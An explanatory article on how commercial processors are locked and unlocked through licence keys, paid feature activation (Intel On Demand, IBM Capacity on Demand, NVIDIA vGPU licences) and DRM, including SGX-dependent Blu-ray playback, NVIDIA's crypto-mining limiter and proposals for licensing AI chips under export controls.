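# Licence keys, feature unlocks and digital rights management in commercial processors

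## How a processor can be locked and unlocked

Many commercial processors are sold with working circuits that the buyer cannot use. For example, some of Intel's fourth-generation Xeon server processors contain accelerators, blocks of circuitry that each handle one task, such as compressing data or speeding up a database. Some of these accelerators stay off after the customer has bought the server and switched it on. Lenovo's *Enable Intel® On Demand*, a set of instructions for people who run Lenovo servers, explains how to turn them on. The customer orders a feature, receives a code by e-mail, exchanges the code on a website for a small file issued for that one processor, loads the file and turns the server off. When the server starts again, the accelerator works, with no change to the hardware.

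Intel called this programme Intel On Demand and seems to have dropped it. The company archived the programme's public code repository in November 2025, according to *Intel quietly kills controversial Software Defined Silicon initiative* in Tom's Hardware. The scheme is still a good example because Intel published how it worked.

Feature gating means shipping a chip with some working circuits disabled so that the same silicon can be sold as different products. A related practice, digital rights management (DRM), lets a device use a film, book or program only on the rights holder's terms. In both cases, someone other than the chip's owner decides part of what it can do. In the past few years, a group of researchers has proposed that governments use the same methods to control the chips that train and run artificial intelligence.

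### Four kinds of lock

Makers set some locks permanently at the factory. If one of a processor's cores (its separate computing units) is faulty, the maker can disable it and sell the chip as a model with fewer cores. The maker may also disable cores that passed every test, because demand for the cheaper model exceeds the supply of faulty chips. Buyers generally can't tell which of the two happened. Makers can also permanently disable parts of a chip after sale. On certain data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip that does most AI computing), NVIDIA uses a diagnostic step to permanently switch off faulty memory channels, so that the customer can keep the part instead of returning it.

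Other locks are removed when the customer pays, as with the Xeon accelerators. The locked circuits must work, or the seller would have nothing to sell later. The unlock usually lasts for the life of the chip, and sometimes longer. If a processor fails, the customer can follow Lenovo's instructions to move its features to the replacement by entering the identity numbers of both.

A permission can also expire after a set date or a set amount of use, and then the owner has to get another. The issuer (whoever holds the secret key that signs the permissions) can therefore end the use of the chip or feature by not signing the next one, whereas after a one-off unlock the owner needs nothing more from the seller.

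With DRM, a third party sets the rules, rather than the chip's maker or owner. A film studio, for instance, may require a streaming service to encrypt its films. The viewer's device decrypts them in a protected execution area, a part of the processor whose memory the rest of the computer, including the owner's software, cannot read. The owner can therefore watch the film but not copy it. DRM restricts particular content rather than the chip's own features.

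The protected area can also benefit the owner of the data. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how NVIDIA's recent AI chips keep a cloud customer's code and data hidden from the company that runs the cloud. The same circuit can therefore work against a machine's owner or protect a tenant from that owner, depending on the setting. Whether people object tends to depend on which use they have in mind.

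### How a chip checks a licence

For a licence file that unlocks one more accelerator on a Xeon processor to be worth paying for, it must work only on that processor, and the customer must not be able to write it themselves.

Intel gives each of these processors a Protected Processor Inventory Number. The customer reads this number from the server and types it into Lenovo's website, which returns a licence file. According to the layout Intel (2022) published, the file contains the processor's number, a 64-bit number for the licence itself, a code for the type of licence (one-time or metered) and a list of the features to enable. The licence applies only if the processor number in the file matches the processor's own.

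**Fuses.** Chip designers commonly keep identities, settings and counters in fuses, tiny on-chip elements that can change from 0 to 1 but never back. NVIDIA's *Secure Boot*, a guide to its Jetson computers for robots and similar devices, gives the example of a fuse value of 1, which can become 3 or 5 but never 4. In binary, 1 is 001, so adding a 1 can make it 011 (3) or 101 (5), but 4 is 100, which would require the last digit to return to 0. NVIDIA's *Understanding Security* lists a 128-bit identity number, unique to each chip in the family, among the fuses that the company programs itself. The Xeon licences are stored in a small rewritable memory instead, which suits a product whose customers may want more licences later. That memory wears out, and Intel included flags that warn when it reaches 50, 75 and 90 per cent of its permitted updates.

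A **digital signature** makes a licence invalid if a customer changes even one digit of the processor number in the file. The issuer computes a code, *s*, from the content of the licence, *m*, and a secret private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check whether *s* is valid for *m*, but cannot produce a valid *s* for a different *m*.

Linux kernel documentation (2022) describes a two-stage check on the Xeon. The administrator's software first writes a key certificate to the processor, and then the licence, which Intel calls a capability activation payload. The processor checks the payload against the certificate and, if they match, updates its configuration. A full power-off and restart completes the change. Intel also limits failed attempts between restarts, and the processor keeps a count of its licences that only goes up.

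**Firmware and secure boot.** Firmware, the low-level software that starts and runs a chip, does much of the licence checking. Anyone who could replace it with a version that accepted every licence would not need to buy one. Makers usually prevent this with secure boot. When the chip starts, code permanently built into it checks that the firmware carries the maker's digital signature, and refuses to run it otherwise. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and each chip proves its identity with a key fused into it.

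**Rollback protection** stops a chip from loading old firmware, which carries a genuine signature but may contain a flaw since repaired or predate the lock altogether. Each chip stores the lowest firmware version it will accept in a counter that can only increase. NVIDIA burns some of the fuses for this counter on its own production line, and later software cannot alter them. The counter blocks a flawed release only after it has been raised past that release's version. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) notes that a chip whose owner last updated it before a flawed release can keep loading that release indefinitely.

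**Metering.** To charge by use, a vendor has to measure use. Intel's meter ticks once a second by default and keeps a running total of the time the processor has been powered, with a separate counter for each feature. The customer's software can read the counts as a certificate, and Intel offered metered consumption as an alternative to the one-time licence. A meter can also enforce a limit if the chip compares the count with an allowance and stops when the allowance is used up. Petrie's sample licence grants one chip 10^15 clock cycles, the tiny steps in which a processor works, which last just under six days at two billion cycles a second.

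**Attestation** lets someone at a distance check a chip's state without relying on the owner's word. The chip produces a signed report that proves its identity and the firmware it is running. On the Xeon, the report can also cover digests (short mathematical fingerprints) of the licence and meter records, so the checker could detect altered figures. A failed attestation shows that something differs from what the checker expected, but not why. NVIDIA had to publish an advisory because its own memory repair changed the measurements in the reports and could make healthy GPUs fail attestation.

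Attestation is also the basis for location verification, which establishes roughly where a chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets an upper limit on the distance. The method requires the chip's private key to stay inside the chip. Otherwise, the owner could copy the key into a second machine and leave that machine in the approved country to answer in the chip's place.

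### Three things called a licence

The file in the Xeon example is an activation licence, a signed file or code from the seller that switches on a disabled feature, usually permanently. A customer who never buys one can still use the processor with its original features.

An operating licence is a signed, limited permission without which the whole chip stops working. Petrie's licence for 10^15 cycles is an example, which a government regulator would issue in his design. The checks resemble those on the Xeon (the right identity, a valid signature, a licence that the chip has not used before), but failing them has far larger consequences. Researchers usually call this offline licensing, because the chip can check a licence without an internet connection. The owner of an isolated machine could request a licence by e-mail and carry it over by hand.

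An export licence is a government's legal permission to ship a product abroad, and the chip does not check for it. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes how the US Department of Commerce restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries a year later. The paper also recounts a reported smuggling case in which a buyer set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a local data centre for inspectors to see and then sent them to China. The rules forbade sending the chips to China, but nothing in the chips prevented it. When the paper was published, CNAS knew of no widely deployed technology that would stop an unauthorised user from running an AI chip after export.

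Different kinds of processor licence are easily confused, partly because specialists use the terms differently. CNAS uses "operating licenses" for commercial arrangements that let a seller remotely deactivate certain features, which is closer to feature gating than to a switch for the whole chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) states that the digital licence it proposes is unrelated to export approval. It also cites Intel On Demand as a licensing system that a company has already deployed. Intel On Demand does use a signed licence file, but its licences never controlled whether the processor ran at all.

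Petrie suggests that governments might let chipmakers sell to customers whom the export rules now exclude, provided that the chips need operating licences to run. Such a chip would leave the country under a legal export licence and then need a steady supply of digital licences to keep running.

### What people disagree about

One dispute is over what the buyer has paid for. A seller that ships a complete chip and charges extra for part of it regards the price as covering only the enabled part. Many buyers think they have paid for the whole chip, and that a charge to unlock circuits already inside it makes them pay twice. Factory locks complicate the argument because few people mind when a maker disables a defective core, but customers can't tell whether a disabled core was defective or was a working one disabled to add another model to the price list.

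The other dispute is about government. CNAS argues that a well-designed mechanism in AI chips could enforce export rules more precisely than blanket bans do, without secretly monitoring users. It cites the Clipper chip as a cautionary example. The US National Security Agency developed that chip in the 1990s with a built-in way for officials to access private communications, and it never came into wide use. The comparison is imperfect because an operating licence need not expose anyone's data, but it would let the issuer stop the chip. Critics and supporters disagree over whether any government should have that power, and whether the lock would withstand an owner with physical access to the chip and a strong reason to break it.

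A person's view of paid unlocking does not determine their view of state control. A data-centre manager who resents paying for a dormant accelerator may be content for smuggled AI chips to stop working, and a company that sells unlocks may refuse to build an off switch for a regulator.

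## Paid activation in servers: Intel, IBM and Nvidia

Intel, IBM and NVIDIA have all charged business customers for using hardware already in the customers' data centres. Intel and IBM sold both permanent and pay-per-use unlocks. NVIDIA instead lends a licence to each virtual machine (a computer simulated in software, several of which can share one physical server), which has to keep renewing it. The three companies also put the licence check in different places, which affects how far a customer could interfere with it.

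### Intel On Demand

Intel originally called this scheme Software Defined Silicon. Box (2022) submitted a driver for it to Linux, the operating system on many servers, in *Intel Software Defined Silicon*. The driver passes licences from the operating system to the processor, which checks them.

The administrator sees each processor as a small set of files: one for the key certificate, one for the licence and one that returns a record of the licences on the processor. The driver copies the administrator's data into a mailbox, an area of memory it shares with the processor, adds a number identifying the operation and waits for the processor to report success or failure. A message can hold 1,024 bytes, including eight for that number, so a licence has to fit into about a kilobyte.

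Before sending anything, the driver checks that the processor supports the scheme and that the data will fit. The processor's own circuitry checks the signature. Anyone can modify Linux, so a customer could alter the driver to stop a genuine licence from reaching the processor, but could not make the processor accept a forged one.

**What Intel locked.** Lenovo's *Using Intel® on Demand* (2024) covers five features, starting with the fourth generation of Xeon processors:

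- QuickAssist Technology compresses, encrypts and decrypts data, which frees the processor's cores for other work.
- Dynamic Load Balancer manages queues of work and distributes it among the cores.
- Data Streaming Accelerator moves data between memory, storage and network devices.
- In-Memory Analytics Accelerator speeds up database queries and reduces the memory they need.
- Software Guard Extensions creates protected execution areas for chosen application code. The paid option covered 512 GB of memory.

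Lenovo sold the four accelerators in bundles. The communications and storage bundle combined QuickAssist with the load balancer, so a customer who only wanted faster compression had to buy the load balancer too. A larger version added data streaming. The analytics bundle came with or without data streaming. For the fifth generation, Intel added Virtual RAID on CPU, which lets the processor manage a group of drives, for example by keeping identical copies of the data on two of them. On Demand was the only way to buy the version limited to such copies.

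All the processors in a Lenovo server must have the same On Demand features, so the owner of a two-processor server can't try an accelerator on one processor before paying to activate it on the other.

Customers who chose features when ordering a server could have them activated at the factory. Those who ordered features later received a code by e-mail that was not yet tied to a particular processor. A company upgrading 50 servers could get one code good for 50 activations, and a distributor could buy codes in advance and use them as its customers placed orders.

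The customer must enter the server's model and serial number and the processor's number to exchange the code for the licence file, which Lenovo calls an activation key. A customer who loses a key can search for it on Lenovo's website by code or serial number and download it again.

If the customer loads a key made for a different processor, Lenovo's tool reports an invalid processor number. Other messages mean that the processor already has the licence, that its licence memory is full, or that it needs a power cycle before it can take another. Customers with several keys must install them in the order they obtained them. Lenovo gives no reason, but it may be because the processor's count of licences only goes up.

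Moving features to a replacement processor relies more on trust, because none of the steps switches them off on the old one. The 2022 Linux driver also had no command for removing a licence. If the old processor still worked, the customer would have the features on both processors after paying for them once, though Lenovo would have a record of the transfer.

The processor returns a record called a state certificate. Lenovo's tools can export it in a report that also includes the processor's number and a count of any licences waiting for the next power cycle. Lenovo accepts these reports to correct its own records, but uploading them is optional and the features work without it. Lenovo knows which keys it issued and for which processors, but without the report it can't tell whether the customer installed them.

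**Paying by use.** Intel's metered version reached customers through companies that rent out or manage servers. Intel listed HPE's GreenLake service and phoenixNAP, which rents physical servers over the internet, as providers of the metered version only. Supermicro, Montage Technology and Variscale offered only the one-time licence, and Lenovo offered both. The one-time licence suited owners who expected to need an accelerator for the life of the server. Metering let customers who needed one for a few busy weeks avoid paying for the rest of the year but, unlike the one-time licence, it required the provider to collect usage readings.

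Although Intel appears to have dropped On Demand, customers who bought one-time licences should keep their features, because the processor stores the licences and does not need to contact Intel to use them. Customers can unlock new features only if a seller still issues keys.

### IBM Capacity on Demand

IBM has sold locked capacity for much longer than Intel, and it mostly locks ordinary computing power. A company buying one of IBM's larger Power servers might order a machine with 64 cores and pay to activate 40 of them. The other 24 ship inactive, along with some of the memory. If the company's workload grows, it can buy more activations instead of a new server.

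For a permanent activation, IBM issues a code that works only on a server with a particular serial number. An administrator enters the code at the Hardware Management Console, a separate computer that manages the server. The server's firmware checks the code and releases the additional cores or memory. The server does not need to restart, unlike one with Intel processors, so the customer can add capacity while applications are running. The code contains a sequence number, which prevents the customer from reusing the code to get more cores.

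Inactive cores are useful even to a customer who never pays to activate them, because the server can replace a failing active core with an inactive one at no charge.

IBM has also offered temporary capacity. A trial activation typically lasts 30 days, and the customer is supposed to return the cores or memory before it ends. With Elastic Capacity on Demand, formerly On/Off Capacity on Demand, the customer turned on extra cores for a few days at a time, reported the use to IBM and paid by the processor-day.

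Under a more recent arrangement, Power Enterprise Pools 2.0, IBM activates all the installed cores in a group of servers, and the customer buys a base amount of capacity for the group. The management console sends usage data to an IBM cloud service, which measures use above the base by the minute and deducts it from credits the customer has bought. The customer doesn't have to predict which server will be busy, but IBM receives a continuing record of how much computing the customer does, whereas for a permanent activation it needs to know only which server the code is for.

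IBM Z mainframes, the large machines that many banks use to process transactions, also contain processors that the customer has not paid to use. A configuration record in the machine determines how many processors run, what kinds of work they can do and, on some models, their speed. Customers can buy a permanent upgrade or turn on extra capacity temporarily and pay by the day. They can also buy Capacity Backup, which reserves processors for use if another mainframe fails. Customers may run these processors while they repair the other machine, normally for up to 90 days.

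The Power11 servers and z17 mainframe, which IBM introduced in 2025, still include inactive capacity. The names and terms of the activation options change between generations, and some options are available only on the larger models.

### NVIDIA vGPU licences

NVIDIA's vGPU software lets several virtual machines share a graphics processor (GPU). An engineering firm, for example, might run its designers' desktops in a data centre, with four designers sharing each GPU. The firm has bought the GPUs, but it also needs licences for the virtual machines that use them.

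NVIDIA sells three main licences. Virtual Applications is for programs that run on a server and appear on the user's screen, Virtual PC is for ordinary office desktops, and RTX Virtual Workstation is for professional graphics. The software selects the licence according to the type of virtual GPU, and a workstation licence also covers anything that needs a Virtual PC licence.

The customer assigns the licences it has bought to a licence server, then downloads a small configuration file and copies it to each virtual machine. When a virtual machine starts, NVIDIA's software on it contacts the server and borrows a licence from the shared pool. The software returns the licence when the virtual machine shuts down.

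The pool can be smaller than the number of virtual machines. If the engineering firm has 50 virtual desktops, 40 licences are enough as long as no more than 40 desktops are on at once. By default, a desktop left running overnight keeps its licence. Administrators can instead set each desktop to borrow a licence when a user logs in and return it when the user logs out.

Each loan also has a time limit. NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* for release 16 of the software gives a default of one day, which the administrator can change to anything from ten minutes to seven days. When the loan expires, the virtual machine needs a new licence from the server. A longer loan lets the virtual machine keep working through a longer network failure, but a machine that crashes without returning its licence may keep it out of the pool for longer.

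**What happens without a licence.** A virtual machine starts at full speed whether or not it has a licence. If it still has none after 20 minutes, the software reduces its performance, and it does so again after 24 hours. The guide to release 20 keeps these two steps, and the release 16 guide spells out their effects:

| Time since start without a licence | Graphics | Computing with CUDA |
|---|---|---|
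| Up to 20 minutes | Full speed | Full speed |
| After 20 minutes | At most 15 frames per second | Slower |
| After 24 hours | At most 3 frames per second; some programs fail to display correctly | Stops working |

Without a licence, a desktop is jerky but usable at 15 frames per second, and barely usable at 3. Programs that use CUDA, NVIDIA's system for general calculation on GPUs, including AI, slow down at first and then can't run at all. A missing licence therefore gives a designer a poor picture but eventually stops someone from training an AI model. NVIDIA's *About GRID Licensing Reference* gives the same final limits of 3 frames per second and no CUDA.

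If the firm's licence server fails at noon, a desktop already running can continue for up to a day with the default loan. A desktop that starts at 12:05 runs normally until 12:25 and then slows down. It keeps trying to obtain a licence and returns to full performance as soon as it gets one, although the user may need to restart some programs. The software measures the time from the virtual machine's start, so restarting an unlicensed machine would seem to provide another 20 minutes at full speed.

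NVIDIA's graphics driver and licensing software run inside the virtual machine, where they obtain the licence and apply the limits. Unlike an Intel processor, the GPU does not hold a licence itself. The customer's administrator controls the virtual machine and can change several of the settings, including the length of the loan.

NVIDIA's licence server normally recognises a virtual machine by its MAC address, the number that identifies a network connection. If the machine crashes and restarts with a different network configuration, the server may treat it as a new machine and issue a second licence. NVIDIA tells administrators how to prevent this by giving the machine a fixed address. An Intel licence, by contrast, depends on a number inside the processor.

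NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting* warns that a machine may fail to obtain a licence if someone sets its clock too far back. NVIDIA doesn't explain why, but this presumably stops customers from making an expired licence loan look current.

For some uses, NVIDIA's software does not check for a licence. When a customer gives a whole GPU to one virtual machine for professional 3D graphics, the driver enforces the workstation licence, but when the virtual machine runs office programs, only the software agreement restricts the use. NVIDIA's status tool then reports the GPU as licensed even though it has not borrowed a licence.

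The check can also cover only some of the licences a customer needs. NVIDIA's virtual GPUs for shared applications require a licence for each concurrent user, but the software enforces only one. If 30 people are connected, the other 29 licences depend on the customer's honesty.

Licences can also affect how many screens a physical GPU can drive, and at what resolution. With a workstation licence, a GPU can drive up to four screens, or two at 7680 × 4320. With a Virtual Applications licence, it can drive only one, at 2560 × 1600 under Linux or 1280 × 1024 under Windows.

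How much NVIDIA learns about a customer's licence use depends on where the licence server runs. The customer can use a server that NVIDIA runs in the cloud or install one in its own data centre. With the cloud server, NVIDIA's systems process every loan and return of a licence. The customer's own server has no connection to NVIDIA's licensing website, so an administrator downloads a licence file and loads it by hand. NVIDIA knows what the customer bought and downloaded, but the server does not send it a record of each loan.

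Since version 3.4 of NVIDIA's licensing system, licence files for customers' own servers have expired three years after download. NVIDIA tells customers to install at least version 3.4 before they move to release 18 or later of the vGPU software, because licensing may otherwise fail. Customers who want current software must therefore download a new licence file from NVIDIA's website at least every three years.

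Since release 15, NVIDIA has let a virtual machine with no network connection use a licence file stored on the machine itself. Machines on isolated networks can therefore be licensed without access to a licence server.

The licence server is another system that the customer has to maintain. A server on the customer's premises needs at least four virtual processors, 8 GB of memory and 15 GB of disk space. Nvidia lets customers link up to nine servers so that another can take over if the main one fails.

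Customers who have paid can still have licensing problems. The known problems that NVIDIA listed in November 2026 include licences that stay on loan after someone forcibly turns off a virtual machine, licensing that fails after a Linux driver update on a licensed machine, and a control panel that can wrongly show a system as unlicensed when several people are using it. With Intel's one-time licence, the customer has to activate each feature successfully only once.

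### The three schemes compared

| | Intel On Demand | IBM Capacity on Demand | NVIDIA vGPU licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer pays to use | Accelerators, a larger protected memory area and drive management | Processor cores and, on Power servers, memory | A shared GPU at full performance; more or larger displays on a whole GPU |
| Where the check runs | Inside the processor | In the server's firmware; pools rely on a meter instead | In the driver and licensing software on the virtual machine; some uses depend on the contract alone |
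| Whether the licence expires | One-time licences do not; the metered version charges for use | Permanent activations do not; trials and temporary capacity do | Yes, after one day by default, unless the virtual machine renews it |
| What happens without one | The feature stays off and the rest of the processor works | The extra capacity stays off and the rest of the server works | Full speed for 20 minutes, then reduced; after 24 hours, very slow graphics and no CUDA |
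| What the seller learns | The processor's number when it issues a key; installed licences if the customer uploads a report; usage under the metered version | The server's serial number when it issues a code; usage under the metered versions | Each loan if NVIDIA runs the licence server; purchases and downloads if the customer runs it |

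## Copy protection and limits on use

Intel, IBM and NVIDIA lock some of their hardware until a customer pays to use it. Other locks restrict what an owner can do with fully working hardware. DRM, for example, stops the owner from copying a film. In 2021, NVIDIA sold graphics cards that ran games at full speed but slowed down when their owners used them to mine a cryptocurrency.

### One film, from the server to the screen

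A streaming service that uses digital rights management (DRM) sends its films encrypted. Anyone can copy the encrypted file, but it is useless without the content key, a secret number that decrypts it. Two widely used DRM systems, Microsoft's PlayReady and Google's Widevine, control which devices get the key and what they can do with it.

Microsoft's *Security Level*, part of the PlayReady documentation, covers most of the steps:

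1. The laptop asks the service's licence server for a licence. The request includes a client certificate, which the manufacturer embedded in the device or playback program and which states its security level.
2. The server checks the level and chooses a licence to send. The licence supplies the content key for that device and sets the lowest security level that may use it.
3. The laptop compares its own level with the minimum in the licence. If its level is too low, the film won't play.
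4. The laptop decrypts and decodes the film in its protected execution area, which also holds the key.
5. The laptop checks that the screen supports High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), a system for encrypting the signal on a display cable. It then sends the encrypted picture, which the screen decrypts and shows.

Without HDCP, the owner could record a perfect copy from the display socket. According to Microsoft's *Hardware DRM*, Windows 10 enforces the display output rules from inside the protected execution area too. The viewer can still film the screen, but the copy will be worse.

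A PlayReady licence, like an Intel On Demand licence, works only on the device it was made for, but it unlocks one film instead of part of the processor. The streaming service can also refuse to issue another licence.

### Better pictures for better-protected devices

A service that won't send a film in 4K to a device with weaker protection can send it at a lower resolution instead. PlayReady and Widevine each define three levels of protection. The highest number marks the strongest level in PlayReady but the weakest in Widevine.

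| Level | Where the device handles keys and video | What services typically allow |
|---|---|---|
| PlayReady SL150 | Anywhere, with no protection | Testing only |
| PlayReady SL2000 | Behind software or hardware protection | Commercial films, often at lower resolution |
| PlayReady SL3000 | In a protected execution area | The highest quality, and sometimes films still in cinemas |
| Widevine L3 | In software, with no protected execution area | Usually standard definition |
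| Widevine L2 | Decrypts in the protected area but decodes the video outside it | Usually standard definition |
| Widevine L1 | Entirely in the protected area | High definition and 4K |

The software company Fora Soft reports that almost no device on sale uses Google's middle level. Bitmovin's *Widevine Security Levels in Depth*, a guide for video player developers, associates L1 with high definition, 4K and high dynamic range (a wider range of brightness) on most platforms, especially Android.

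ExpressPlay's *Google Widevine DRM* explains that L2 and L3 devices show standard definition whatever the subscription plan, even if the device could display a higher resolution. ExpressPlay sells DRM services and is describing the usual practice. The DRM system reports to the service how well a device protects video, and the service and the film's owner decide what to send.

The browser can also matter. According to DoveRunner's *Supporting PlayReady SL3000 on Windows Chrome*, SL3000 playback on Windows used to work only in Microsoft's Edge and now also works in Google's Chrome on Windows 11. Before Chrome support, two people with identical laptops and subscriptions could get different resolutions for the same film if one used Edge and the other used Chrome.

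### Who sets the rules

The licence server relies on the certificate and never inspects the laptop. Microsoft describes a device with a higher security level as one that "has claimed to be" more robust. That claim is backed by contract, since a manufacturer must accept Microsoft's Compliance and Robustness Rules to put PlayReady in a product. These rules specify how well the product must protect keys and video.

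Microsoft uses the term "intermediate product" for a component, such as a chip with PlayReady built in, that another company will put in a television or phone. The maker must meet Microsoft's PlayReady rules and document a security review using the company's checklist before distributing it. Two of the checklist's five categories concern the protected execution area. The maker then gives the results to the companies building the finished devices.

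Film studios don't need a contract with each chip maker, because Microsoft writes the rules with the studios' demands in mind. According to Microsoft's *PlayReady Hardware DRM*, the company developed its hardware version and a new set of rules in response to content owners' requirements for 4K and for films released early. Microsoft designed SL3000 to satisfy a wide range of producers, including those of premium Hollywood films, according to its *Product Overview*.

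Digital Content Protection, a subsidiary of Intel, licenses HDCP to companies that make players and screens. AACS LA, which Disney, Warner Bros., Intel, Microsoft and several other companies founded, licenses the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which encrypts Blu-ray discs. If a manufacturer refuses the terms, its product can't play the protected films.

The owner of the device is not a party to these contracts, and the terms can change after the sale. Fora Soft lists dates on which Google will revoke versions of its Widevine software for desktop computers, and reports that Google will close its Cloud License Service in April 2027. Streaming companies that rely on that service will need another way to issue licences to their viewers' devices.

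### Ultra HD Blu-ray and the end of SGX

Even people who owned 4K films on Ultra HD Blu-ray depended on a feature of Intel's processors, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), to play them on a computer. SGX creates protected execution areas, and Intel later sold larger ones through On Demand.

According to gHacks' *Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-Ray playback on PCs* (2022), playing an Ultra HD Blu-ray disc on a Windows PC required SGX support in the processor and motherboard, HDCP 2.2 for the display, and AACS 2.0, though some discs used AACS 2.1. The player software decrypted the film inside an SGX enclave.

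Intel introduced SGX with its sixth generation of Core processors and dropped it from the eleventh, according to TechPowerUp's *Intel and Windows 11 Deprecating SGX Breaks 4K Blu-ray Playback* (2022). Intel confirmed on its support site that computers with eleventh-generation or later processors can't play Ultra HD Blu-ray because Intel removed SGX. Ordinary high-definition Blu-ray discs still worked.

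Someone who replaced an old PC with a faster one in 2022 could move the same drive, disc, monitor and player software to the new machine and find that the film no longer played in 4K, because the new processor lacked the kind of protection that the studios' rules required. The owner could not add it.

Owners of older computers could also lose playback. CyberLink, which makes the popular disc-playing program PowerDVD, warns in *Why can't I play Ultra HD Blu-ray movies* that new Intel drivers or versions of Windows may end support for SGX on machines that have it. The company decided it could no longer support Ultra HD Blu-ray discs on newer processors and the latest versions of Windows. It advised owners who wanted to keep watching them to stay with seventh- to tenth-generation Core processors and to check for SGX support before each update. Owners who follow this advice may have to put off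 other updates, including security fixes.

Few people were affected. TechPowerUp attributed the delay in noticing the problem to the small number of modern PCs with Blu-ray drives. In *Intel 11th and 12th Gen chips can't play 4K blu-rays*, PC Gamer thought removing SGX was mostly for the best but complained that DRM had again interfered with people playing films they had paid for. In many countries, an owner who wanted to bypass the lock would also have to consider laws against breaking copy protection.

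### Slowing down Ethereum miners

NVIDIA's Lite Hash Rate limiter restricted the use of graphics cards for mining ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. Until September 2022, people could earn ether by mining, in which computers competed to solve a puzzle by making enormous numbers of guesses. The number of guesses a computer makes per second is its hash rate, and graphics cards had high hash rates.

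In early 2021, one high-end RTX 3090 card could earn about $15 a day from mining, according to *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (Smith and Cutress, 2021). Professional miners bought cards by the pallet, sometimes directly from distributors, which left fewer for gamers.

In February 2021, NVIDIA announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the driver for its new RTX 3060 card would detect signs of Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by about half. The stated aim was to get the cards to gamers by making them less attractive to miners. NVIDIA also launched a separate line of mining cards, the Cryptocurrency Mining Processor (CMP), which had no display outputs and so were no use for gaming.

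In May, Wuebbling's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* announced that NVIDIA would extend the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. Their boxes would carry the label "Lite Hash Rate" or "LHR", and cards people already owned would keep their full speed. NVIDIA hoped more cards would reach gamers "at better prices".

The driver detected Ethereum mining, so a miner might have avoided the limit by installing an older driver. NVIDIA had also accidentally released a driver that partly disabled the limit on the RTX 3060. NVIDIA therefore changed the firmware on the new cards so that they would work only with a recent driver (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*). The new 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards needed version 466.71 or later.

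Ethereum mining was unusually easy to recognise because memory speed limited how fast a card could mine, and nearly all the work was reading from random places in that memory. Games and most other calculations behave differently. Smith had not seen the limiter slow any other work on the RTX 3060.

Smith also saw commercial reasons for the limit. NVIDIA charged more for its CMP cards, and a mining card with no display output couldn't compete with new GeForce cards on the second-hand market when mining became unprofitable. Used cards had added to a glut after an earlier boom ended in 2018. NVIDIA did not limit its most expensive gaming card, the $1,500 RTX 3090, because its high price already made it less profitable for miners.

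**Effect on prices.** Cards remained expensive after the limiter arrived. Wilson (2022), in *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns*, collected resale prices for unused cards from June to September 2021, just after the limited cards went on sale:

| Card | Launch price | Average resale price | Resale as a share of launch price |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 (no limited version) | $1,499 | $2,308 | 154% |
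| RTX 3080 | $699 | $1,661 | 238% |
| RTX 3070 | $499 | $1,103 | 221% |
| RTX 3060 Ti | $399 | $1,027 | 257% |

Wilson didn't separate limited cards from older unlimited ones or compare prices before and after the change, so we can't tell from the figures what prices would have been without the limiter. But the figures do show that demand still far exceeded supply at the launch prices.

Wilson's model of the market also suggests why halving the hash rate might not have been enough to deter miners. If miners set the price of a card, they will pay up to *a* × *H* × *E* × *T*, where *H* is its hash rate, *E* the price of ether, *T* the time they expect to mine and *a* the ether earned per unit of hash rate per unit of time. Halving *H* halves what a miner will pay. If the average resale price of $1,661 reflected what miners would pay for an unlimited RTX 3080, they would still pay about $830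 for a limited one, more than the $699 launch price. The model leaves out electricity costs, which would lower the figure.

Ether's price affected the prices of some cards. When ether rose by 1 per cent in a day, the price of the RTX 3080 rose by about 0.22 per cent and that of the 3060 Ti by 0.19 per cent. The other two cards showed no significant link. By December 2021 the link had disappeared for the 3060 Ti and weakened for the 3080, which Wilson connects to Ethereum's approaching move away from mining.

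Miners said the limiter had little effect. In PC Gamer's *Miners say Nvidia's cryptocurrency limiter hasn't deterred them from buying GPUs*, one miner with nearly 30 RTX 3060s fitted with the limiter said he bought them because more were available. NiceHash, a mining platform, claimed that the limit "did not discourage miners at all", although its business depended on people continuing to mine. Shilov (2022), in *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs*, held that the limiter made the cards somewhat less attractive even though mining programs soon got round it.

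NVIDIA reported in its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results* that nearly all its current desktop GeForce cards were shipping with the mining limiter, but that it had "limited visibility" into how much mining affected demand. Sales of its CMP mining cards came to $550 million for the year but fell from $105 million to $24 million between the last two quarters, so miners weren't moving to them in growing numbers.

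Graphics card prices fell in 2022, when mining became less profitable. The Block's *A look at the trends driving down GPU prices* cited a dealer in used cards who said prices were dropping by 3 to 4 per cent a week. In June, Fortune (2022) reported that miners might be selling their spare cards as cryptocurrencies collapsed. A co-chief executive of the card maker ASUSTek told the magazine that falling demand from miners was returning the market to normal. The limiter is unlikely to explain the fall in prices, because NVIDIA had already been fitting it to nearly all new cards while prices were high.

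On 15 September 2022, Ethereum switched to a system that doesn't use mining. About a month later, NVIDIA released a driver that no longer limited cryptocurrency mining on its RTX 30-series GPUs. PC Gamer tested the driver by mining ethereum classic, a smaller currency that uses a nearly identical method, and reported the results in *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022). The hash rate of an RTX 3080 Ti rose from 75 to 103 million guesses per second. The free driver gave owners the full mining speed of their hardware, but by then there was little profitable use for it.

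### NVIDIA's ban on data-centre use

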